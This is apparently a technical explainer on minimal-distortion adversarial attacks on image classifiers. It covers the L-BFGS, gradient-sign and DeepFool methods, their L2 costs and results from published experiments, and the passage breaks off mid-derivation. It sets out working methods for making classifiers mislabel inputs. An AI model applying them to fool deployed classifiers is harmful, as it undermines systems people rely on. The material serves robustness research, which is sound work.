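# L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner L2: minimal-distortion attacks on neural networks

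## Adversarial examples and the minimal-distortion problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack of 2016 search for the smallest change that causes such an error, mostly in images. Researchers use them mainly to measure robustness. A classifier is less robust at a given image when a smaller change is enough to make it mislabel that image.

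Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a viewer can hardly see the change, yet AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the pictures in their illustration "ostrich". On one small network for handwritten digits, their adversarial changes caused an error on every image, while random noise about five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of them. A classifier can therefore be stable under small changes in almost any random direction and still fail when an image is changed slightly in a specific direction.

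Linear spam filters had shown the same weakness by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The weakness persists even in a classifier with a defence against such attacks. This classifier, one of those in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), labels 79.1% of a sample of photographs correctly, but only 53.1% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range.

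### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a greyscale image with n pixels as a vector x of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. The network turns this vector into one score per class. These scores are called logits and written Z(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

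Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, gives an image the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 and the label is "cat". The logit margin, which is the difference between two logits, is 2 between cat and dog and 3 between cat and fox. It is zero on the boundary between two classes.

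Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a chosen class. In this example, it is 0.17 for cat and 2.17 for dog. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy of the correct class. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, either to raise the cross-entropy of the correct class or to lower that of a wrong one. Both use a gradient to choose the adjustments. The attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, which has n numbers, one for each pixel, showing how fast the chosen quantity rises as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all n numbers. Without it, the attacker would have to nudge the pixels one at a time and run the network after each nudge.

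Computing this gradient requires white-box access, which NIST defines as full knowledge of the system, including its architecture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also assumes this access. The assumption favors the attacker because the aim is to test a classifier against the worst case. It is also more realistic than it looks, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on transfer, the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one it was made for.

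Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, in 1,000 classes.

### The size of a change

The attacker adds a vector δ to the image. The L0 norm of δ is the number of pixels that change. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. If the pixels of a three-pixel image change by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the L0 norm is 2, the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L∞ norm is 0.4. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms perfectly measures what a person would notice. From here on, L2 distortion means the L2 norm of δ with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

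Distortion figures in the early papers need to be converted to L2. Szegedy and colleagues report the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so the 0.058 they report for one network is an L2 distortion of 0.058 × 28, or about 1.62. An attacker could produce that distortion by changing every pixel by 0.058, or by turning two or three pixels from black to white. The conversion factor grows with image size, so on a 299 by 299 colour image, the size Carlini and Wagner use for ImageNet, the same 0.058 would be an L2 distortion of about 30.

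Carlini and Wagner also describe their L2 distance as "root-mean-square", but they do not divide by √n. Switching one pixel from full on to full off therefore counts as 1.0 in their units, compared with 0.036 under Szegedy's formula on MNIST. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses a third convention, dividing the L2 norm of the change by the L2 norm of the image. Converting its figures to plain L2 distortions requires the L2 norms of the original images.

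### The formal problem

For an image x with n pixel values and a target label t, the minimal-distortion problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂
subject to C(x + δ) = t
and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last line is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel within its valid range. Szegedy and colleagues formulated the problem this way in 2013, and apart from the choice of norm it has hardly changed. This version describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the network should output. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the middle line becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label.

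The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima. Carlini and Wagner therefore regard an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They use targeted attacks throughout and report results separately for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target. Distances for the hardest target are not directly comparable with untargeted distances in other papers, which measure the distortion needed to cause any error.

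The objective and the box constraint are convex, but the label constraint generally is not, because the straight line between two images with the desired label can pass through images with other labels. If the set of images with the desired label were convex too, any local minimum would be the global one, and a downhill search would find it.

It does so even for a linear classifier, though only mildly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the images labeled "cat" as filling a convex polyhedron with at most one flat face per rival class. An untargeted attack must leave this polyhedron, and the region outside it is not convex, since a line between points on opposite sides passes through the polyhedron. But there are only a few faces to check, and the distance to each is the logit margin divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Suppose that in the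 example above this length is 4 for cat and dog and 10 for cat and fox. The dog boundary is then at distance 2/4 = 0.5 and the fox boundary at 3/10 = 0.3, so fox is the nearest error even though it has the lowest logit.

Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to one convex polytope in the space of images, and the network is linear inside that polytope. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) treats the region with a given label as a union of such polytopes, which is generally not convex. The minimal distortion is then the radius of the largest ball around x that fits inside the union. If the decision boundary within x's own polytope is closer to x than the polytope's walls are, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks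 via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the distance to that boundary is the minimal distortion. Otherwise, the nearest misclassified point may lie several polytopes away, in a direction that the gradient at x does not indicate.

Another, more practical obstacle is that the constraint on the label has no useful gradient, because at almost every input a tiny change to the pixels leaves the label unchanged. Both attacks therefore replace the constraint with a smooth penalty, which they add to the distance.

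No algorithm is likely to find the minimal distortion efficiently for every network. For ReLU networks, deciding whether any adversarial example exists within a given L∞ distance is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that approximation is hard too. For the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP. Both results concern the worst case, and neither covers L2. They explain why attacks come without a guarantee, though attacks may still do well on the networks people actually train.

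### Smallest change or fixed budget

Many attacks instead have a fixed budget: they set a maximum perturbation size ε in advance and look for any error within it, usually by maximising the loss. *AttackBench*, a 2025 comparison of attacks by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, treats minimal-distortion and fixed-budget attacks as two ways of handling the same trade-off between a confident error and a small change. Both approaches date from 2013. According to NIST, Szegedy's group minimised the change, while Biggio and colleagues independently sought errors of maximum confidence.

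A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded on each image at ε. These results give the robust accuracy at ε, which is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. A minimal-distortion attack, also called a minimum-norm attack, gives a distance for each image. Suppose that it finds errors on five correctly labelled images at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3. Robust accuracy against this attack is then 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1.0, and one can calculate it for any other budget without running the attack again. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) stresses this advantage. It guards against an unlucky choice of ε, since one defence can look better than another at one budget and worse at the next. The search is harder, however, because the attacker has to find an error and then keep shrinking the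 perturbation, whereas any error within the budget is enough for a fixed-budget attack.

### Upper and lower bounds

Any distance that an attack reports is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers*, because a better search might find a closer adversarial example. In the linear example, an attacker who targeted only the runner-up class would report 0.5 and miss the error at 0.3. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because either the classifier may be robust or the attack may be poor.

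A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain a simple one. Suppose moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of logits by more than L × d, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Moving the logits by a distance s can reduce the margin between two of them by at most √2 × s, which happens when one falls as much as the other rises. So no change to the input shorter than margin / (√2 × L) can flip the label. With the margin of 2 from the example and L = 10, the bound is 0.14. The true minimum of 0.3 lies between this bound and the careless attacker's 0.5.

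Szegedy and colleagues proposed bounding a network's Lipschitz constant L by multiplying the bounds of its layers, but for an ordinary network the result can be too large to give a useful guarantee. The eight layer bounds they list for AlexNet multiply to roughly 790,000, so even a logit margin of 10 would guarantee stability only up to an L2 distortion of about 0.000009. Networks designed from the start to keep L small get far more useful guarantees, but that doesn't help in judging a network already trained in the usual way.

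On very small networks, one can find the minimum distortion almost exactly by narrowing the range between a lower and an upper bound. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, starting with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound equal to the distance of an example found by a Carlini-Wagner attack. They then used Reluplex, a program that checks properties of ReLU networks exactly, to determine whether any adversarial example lay within a distance between the two. If Reluplex found one, they lowered the upper bound, and otherwise they raised the lower bound. They repeated this until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other, using the L∞ and L1 norms. When the attack's example was much farther away than the true minimum, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Many of the searches ran out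 of time, even though the network had only 24 neurons in each hidden layer.

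## Why gradient-sign steps use more L2 distance than needed

The cheapest way to attack a network with its gradient is to compute the gradient once and move every pixel by the same amount, up or down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method. For a training loss J and a correct label y, it is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

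Here ∇J is the gradient with respect to the image, sign replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0, and ε sets how far each pixel moves. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The formula gives the change that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear in the pixels and no pixel could move by more than ε. Every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. A pixel with a tiny entry adds only a little to the loss, but moving it as far as the others does not increase the L∞ norm. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a linear classifier, no other change within the L∞ limit raises the loss more. They also wanted a fast method, because training a network on adversarial examples requires a constant supply of new ones, and L-BFGS was too slow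 to provide it.

On MNIST, a gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25 made a simple softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 distortion of 7, more than four times the 1.62 that Szegedy's group reported for one of their MNIST networks. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

The iterative gradient sign method, which Carlini and Wagner credit to Kurakin and colleagues, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each:

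x₀ = x
xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇J(xᵢ, y)))

The clip function pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song et al., 2021) sets the step size to α = ε/T for T steps, so a pixel that always moves in the same direction ends up exactly ε from where it began.

### The cost in a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier has a logit margin of m between two classes, and let w be the gradient of that margin. The shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary has length m/‖w‖₂ and points in the direction −w. A sign step of size ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w, so it reaches the boundary when ε = m/‖w‖₁. Because all n pixels move by ε, the step's L2 length is m√n/‖w‖₁.

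Suppose four pixels have w = (6, 2, 1, 1) and m = 2. The L2 norm of w is √42, or about 6.48, so the shortest change in L2 has length 2/6.48 ≈ 0.309. It moves the pixels by 0.286, 0.095, 0.048 and 0.048, in proportion to their influence on the margin. The absolute entries of w add up to 10, so the sign step moves every pixel by 2/10 = 0.2 and has length 0.2 × √4 = 0.400, about 30% more. Under L∞ the sign step is smaller, because its largest change is 0.2 rather than 0.286.

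In general, the sign step is longer than needed by a factor of √n‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. This is the reciprocal of the cosine of the angle between the gradient w and its sign, a cosine that Cheng and colleagues derive. If all entries of w have the same magnitude, the cosine is 1 and the sign step uses no extra distance. If one pixel has nearly all the influence, the factor approaches √n, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels.

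If the gradient's entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. In a large image, ‖w‖₁ is then close to 0.80nσ and ‖w‖₂ is close to √n·σ, so the factor is about √(π/2), or 1.25. Real gradients can be more uneven. An illustration in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) has a cosine of 0.64, which gives a factor of about 1.56. In both cases, the geometry alone explains only a modest gap.

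An attacker who wants a small L2 distance can step along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) mentions an adaptation of the method to L2. This avoids the extra L2 distance that comes from taking the sign, but such steps still go further than needed for other reasons.

### Overshooting, rival classes and curved boundaries

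One reason is the size of the step. If the attacker in the four-pixel example had set ε to 0.3 in advance, the sign step would have had a length of 0.6, almost twice the minimum, and the last 0.2 would have been past the boundary. Taking smaller steps does not fix this by itself. On a linear classifier the signs of the gradient stay the same, so an iterative attack that uses its whole budget ends at the same point as the single step. Where the signs change, steps of a fixed size can jump back and forth across the best point, as Cheng and colleagues show with a toy problem. Measuring a distance with either method requires a search for the smallest ε that works on each image.

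Cross-entropy also adds distance when there are more than two classes, because its gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the rival classes, each weighted by the probability of that class. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a fox, the direction towards dog has length 4 and weight 0.114, and the direction towards fox has length 10 and weight 0.042. They contribute 0.46 and 0.42, so the gradient points between them. If the two directions are perpendicular, a step along this gradient must cover 0.44 to reach the fox boundary, which is only 0.30 away.

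Curved boundaries make this problem worse, because the gradient at the original image describes the network only near that image. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method with randomly chosen target classes and allowed any ε, but it reached the target on only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images. For the rest, no step length along the initial direction worked. The iterative method, which corrects its direction at each step, succeeded on every image.

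### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to do without a preset step size by solving the linear problem again and again. At the current point it does the following:

1. For each rival class, compute the logit margin between the original label and that class, and the gradient of this margin.
2. Divide each margin by the L2 norm of its gradient, as for a linear classifier, to estimate the distance to that class's boundary.
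3. Pick the class with the smallest distance and move straight to its estimated boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The step length therefore adapts to each image. At the end, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. This version needs only first derivatives, so DeepFool does not use the Hessian.

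DeepFool is greedy and, as its paper states, may miss the smallest change. Suppose that raising two pixels by a and b gives a logit margin of 1 − a − 2ab. At the original image only the first pixel affects the margin, so DeepFool raises it by 1, reaches the boundary and stops without searching for a closer point. But raising the second pixel makes the first one more effective. The nearest boundary point is at about a = 0.57 and b = 0.37, an L2 distance of 0.68 instead of 1.

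At the nearest boundary point, the line back to the original image must be perpendicular to the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, used this to test DeepFool's results on CIFAR-10 networks. They measured the cosine between DeepFool's change to the image and the perpendicular direction, which should be 1. It was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early design, but 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger residual network. DeepFool also often went too far along its own direction, since many of its changes on the ResNet-18 still fooled the network after being shrunk by almost 10%. They proved that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if the classifier is smooth enough and a boundary is close by, but the proof doesn't establish which boundary point the steps reach.

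The remedy is to project the change onto the perpendicular direction and run DeepFool again from there. In the two-pixel example, one projection and one more linear step reduce the distance from 1 to 0.72. On a standard ImageNet network, the repaired attack lowered the median distance from 0.31 to 0.09, so DeepFool's change can be more than three times as long as needed.

### Measurements under L2

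Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and L-BFGS. The table gives the average L2 norm of the change divided by that of the image, and the time per image. They ran the ImageNet networks on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s | 0.25 in over 4 s |
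| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 0.05 s | 0.39 in 0.01 s | 0.12 in over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 0.22 s | 0.13 in 0.05 s | 0.039 in over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 in 0.51 s | 0.035 in 0.05 s | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 0.80 s | 0.047 in 0.08 s | – |

L-BFGS found changes 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's and took more than thirty times as long. Gradient sign was four to ten times faster than DeepFool, but its changes were about four to five times as large as DeepFool's on the small networks and 13 to 25 times as large on ImageNet. On the MNIST LeNet, its average change was as large as the image.

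Much of this gap comes from using a single ε for each network. This was the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so an image that needed only a small step received the same large step as the rest.

Results in the same paper make it possible to separate this effect from that of the sign. DeepFool also has an L∞ version, which takes sign steps but calculates their length from the margin. On the four small networks, gradient sign needed 1.9 to 3 times as much L∞ distance as this version. A sign step has the ideal shape for L∞, so the excess must come from the shared ε, the single gradient and the detour between classes. Dividing the L2 gap by the L∞ gap cancels ε and leaves roughly the factor by which the sign itself increases L2 distance, which is between 1.3 and 2.3 for the four networks. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, but it is not far from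 the 1.25 to 1.56 of the linear case.

Carlini and Wagner test both gradient sign methods only under L∞, so their tables can't show how much L2 distance a sign step wastes. The only earlier attack they test under L2 is DeepFool, which their own L2 attack beats. The iterative sign method does very well under L∞. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, its average distance was 0.0078, slightly less than the 0.0092 of their own L∞ attack.

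In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) made a fairer L2 comparison by letting gradient sign use the smallest successful ε for each image. Their printed formula for gradient sign omits the sign function, probably by mistake. They used the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 network designs as Carlini and Wagner and accepted any wrong label. Converted from their squared distances per pixel value, the median L2 distortions were 5.7 for gradient sign and 1.8 for DeepFool on MNIST, and 0.28 and 0.13 on CIFAR-10. On three ImageNet networks, gradient sign needed 2.3, 3.7 and 4.3 times as much distance as DeepFool. These factors of roughly two to four are well below those in the DeepFool paper but still larger than the linear case predicts, which is consistent with losses from relying on a single gradient.

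When ε is preset, the L2 distance of a sign attack depends mostly on ε and little on the network. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured average L2 distances on CIFAR-10 of 0.863 for the fast sign method, 0.368 for the iterative one and 0.235 for DeepFool. The fast method changed each pixel value by at most 0.016. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a distance of 0.016 × √3,072, or about 0.89, which is close to the measured 0.863. The iterative method's distance was much smaller largely because its limit was half as high. DeepFool's examples also went past the decision boundary. The network gave their wrong labels an average probability of 73%, but two classes tie on the boundary, so neither can have more than 50% there.

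The excess distance can also mislead someone who is trying to make a network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their four small networks for five more passes over adversarial examples. With DeepFool's examples, robustness rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks. With gradient-sign examples, it sometimes fell, and the test error of Network in Network rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. They suspected that the gradient-sign changes were too large, and robustness also suffered when they doubled or tripled DeepFool's changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had lowered the test error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84% with gradient-sign examples, but they mixed the losses on clean and altered images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then measured robustness with both attacks during a gentler training run on gradient-sign examples. The gradient-sign measurements exaggerated the benefit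 of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass that DeepFool detected.

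## The L-BFGS attack and what curvature contributes

Gradient-sign steps and DeepFool use only first derivatives. An earlier attack, which Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013, also estimates curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the image changes. The attack is named after its optimiser, L-BFGS, a limited-memory version of a method that Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno published in 1970.

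### The penalty and the search for c

Because the label of an image has no useful gradient, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition C(x + δ) = t with the cross-entropy of the target label t:

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t)
subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The penalty constant c weights the distance. If c is too large, the best δ is close to zero and the label stays the same, while a small c lets the loss dominate and the change can be large. The closest adversarial example therefore comes from the largest c that still produces the target label. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for "the minimum c > 0" that does so, which is incorrect for their formula but would fit one in which c multiplies the loss, as in Carlini and Wagner's later attack.

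The earlier cat image shows the effect, if cat and dog are the only classes. Its logit margin is 2 and falls by 4 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.5 away. Carlini and Wagner square the distance when they restate the L-BFGS attack, which makes the penalty smooth at δ = 0. The objective at distance d is then cd² + ln(1 + e^(2 − 4d)). For c = 4, its minimum is at d = 0.33, where the label is still "cat". The minimum is on the boundary at 0.5 for c = 2, at 0.67 for c = 1, and at 1.19 for c = 0.1. An attacker who actually used the smallest c would get an image far beyond the boundary.

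The same ordering holds for any loss. Let δ₁ be the best change for c₁ and δ₂ the best change for a larger c₂. Under its own constant, each change does at least as well as the other, and adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(‖δ₁‖ − ‖δ₂‖) ≥ 0. So raising c never lengthens the best change. But this assumes the optimiser finds the global minimum for every c. L-BFGS finds a local one, so the search over c can end with a change that is longer than necessary.

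According to Szegedy and colleagues, the method would be exact if the loss were convex. This is true with two classes, because the image has the target label exactly when its cross-entropy is below ln 2. With more classes it is not quite true, even for a linear classifier, because cross-entropy depends on every rival class and can lead the image off the shortest path to the target label. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out a more basic problem with penalty methods, which is that they may not return a solution that satisfies the original constraint, so the attacker has to check the label after every run.

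Under some conditions, using a penalty even makes it possible to prove that a result is the closest one. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, minimise ½‖δ‖² + η · f(x + δ), where f is the logit margin and η is a weight. The distance term has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so if the curvature of the margin term is never below −1, the sum is convex and a downhill search finds its global minimum. If this minimum lies on the boundary, where f = 0, no other boundary point can be closer, because a closer one would have a lower objective. With bounds on the curvature of networks that have smooth activation functions, they found provably closest boundary points in 44.17% of cases on a two-layer MNIST network, 22.59% on a three-layer one and 19.53% on a four-layer one. The bounds get looser with depth, and Szegedy's group had no such bounds.

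### From Newton's step to L-BFGS

For a fixed c, the attacker has an ordinary minimisation problem. Call the objective F and its gradient g. Near the current image, a quadratic model approximates the effect of a step p:

F(x + p) ≈ F(x) + gᵀp + ½ pᵀBp

B is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If B is positive definite, the model has its minimum at p = −B⁻¹g, which is Newton's step. The step is long in directions where the gradient changes slowly and short where it changes quickly.

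The difficulty is the size of B. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) calculate in *LP-BFGS Attack* that it would take 144 gigabytes for a 256 by 256 pixel colour image. For an MNIST image it would take only about 2.5 megabytes, but computing it exactly would still require hundreds of extra passes through the network at every step. Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from gradients alone, and *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) presents them as the practical alternative to Newton's method.

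BFGS builds its estimate from the steps that it has already taken. Let s be the last step and y the difference between the gradients after and before it. On an exactly quadratic function, Bs = y. BFGS requires its new estimate to satisfy this equation, called the secant equation, and otherwise changes the old estimate as little as possible. It usually works with the inverse, H, so that it doesn't have to solve a system of equations at every step:

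H_new = (I − ρsyᵀ) H (I − ρysᵀ) + ρssᵀ, with ρ = 1/(yᵀs)

The next search direction is −Hg.

L-BFGS never writes H down. It keeps only the latest pairs of s and y, often between 5 and 20, and calculates the product Hg from them:

1. Set q = g. Going from the newest pair to the oldest, compute a = (sᵀq)/(yᵀs), store it, and subtract a · y from q.
2. Multiply q by (yᵀs)/(yᵀy), using the newest pair. This number is a rough overall estimate of the inverse curvature.
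3. Going from the oldest pair to the newest, compute b = (yᵀq)/(yᵀs) and add (a − b) · s to q, using the a stored for that pair.
4. Take −q as the search direction.

Ten pairs for the 256-by-256 image take about 16 megabytes instead of 144 gigabytes.

A line search then tries step lengths until one satisfies the two Wolfe conditions, which require that the objective has fallen enough and that the slope along the search direction has flattened enough. The second condition guarantees that yᵀs is positive, which keeps the estimated curvature positive and the next direction downhill. Each trial requires one forward and one backward pass.

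L-BFGS has to be modified to keep each pixel between 0 and 1. The usual modified version, L-BFGS-B, first follows the downhill gradient and bends the path whenever a pixel reaches either limit. At the first point where the quadratic model stops decreasing along this path, it freezes the pixels that have reached a limit and applies the quasi-Newton step to the others. Clipping an ordinary quasi-Newton step would work less well, because the step for each pixel is calculated on the assumption that the others move as planned. On MNIST, many pixels start at a limit because the background is black.

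A quadratic function of two variables shows how the stored gradients help. Let F(a, b) = ½(a² + 9b²) and let the search start at (9, 1), where the gradient is (9, 9). Gradient descent and L-BFGS both begin with a step along −(9, 9), and an exact line search takes them to (7.2, −0.8). Gradient descent then steps against the gradient there, (7.2, −7.2), to reach (5.76, 0.64), and keeps zigzagging. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum, so it takes 31 steps to reduce that distance a thousandfold.

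L-BFGS compares the two gradients. Both variables fell by 1.8, but the first entry of the gradient fell by 1.8 and the second by 16.2, so the curvature along b is nine times the curvature along a. Using this single pair of changes in the variables and the gradient, the recursion gives a direction proportional to (−9, 1). From (7.2, −0.8), this direction points straight at the minimum, and the second line search reaches it. Newton's method would have reached the minimum in one step, but it requires the Hessian.

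L-BFGS often does less well in training neural networks. *Towards Practical Second-Order Optimizers in Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of weights and the noise from computing gradients on small random batches. An attack usually has no such noise, because the network is fixed and the gradient is computed exactly on a single image. An image also has far fewer pixels than a modern network has weights.

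### The experiments of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six small MNIST networks and measured the average distortion at which accuracy on the training images fell to zero. The table converts their root-mean-square figures to L2 distortion. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training.

| Network | Test error | Distortion per pixel | L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
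| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Strong weight decay more than doubled the distance for the linear classifier, but the classifier then misclassified one in five test images without any attack. The networks with hidden layers were much more accurate than the linear classifier with the weakest decay, but almost no harder to attack.

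Random noise was far less harmful. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the usual adversarial distortion, made the digits almost unreadable to a person, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value, about a tenth of the MNIST figures. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, AlexNet's input size, this is an L2 distortion of about 2.5. The ImageNet changes were therefore no smaller than the MNIST ones in plain L2, but they were spread over almost two hundred times as many values. Szegedy and colleagues picked the images they displayed at random and discarded none. The attack also worked on a car detector built on QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on unlabelled YouTube images.

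All these distances are upper bounds. In the DeepFool comparison, L-BFGS found slightly larger perturbations than an attack that uses no curvature information.

Szegedy's group was most surprised that the examples transferred between networks. The network with 100 units per layer made no errors on the clean training images, but it misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the network with 200 units per layer. In the other direction, the error rate was only 6.6%. Some of the other error rates make transfer look stronger than it was. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the clean images. Examples made for this linear classifier transferred best, with error rates between 34% and 76% on the other five networks, and they also had by far the largest distortion.

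A second experiment separated the effect of the training data from that of the architecture. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half. They trained networks A and B, which differ in size, on the first half, and network C, which has the same design as A, on the second. Then they made adversarial examples from the test images and measured each network's error on them. They also scaled up each perturbation, raising the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1.

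| Test images changed by | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Attack on B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Attack on C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Attack on A, lengthened | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Attack on B, lengthened | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Attack on C, lengthened | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

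With changes of the original length, most of the examples transferred only a little better than noise, as one would expect of images just across one network's boundary. Making the changes about two thirds longer raised the error that examples made for A caused on C from 5.9% to 43%. The direction of the change therefore transfers between networks much better than the exact distance to the boundary does. An attacker who wants transfer has to accept more than the minimal distortion, and Carlini and Wagner later included this choice in their attack as the confidence parameter κ.

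Szegedy and colleagues also trained a network on a pool of adversarial examples that they continually updated. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting. They saw an improvement only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers, and examples for the higher layers seemed more useful than altered images.

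### The curvature of a ReLU network

None of these experiments isolates the contribution of curvature. For a ReLU network one can at least calculate how much there is. Inside one of its polytopes, the logits are a linear function of the pixels, Z(x) = Jx + b, where J has one row per class. Their second derivatives are zero. All the curvature of the cross-entropy comes from the softmax function:

∇²loss = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

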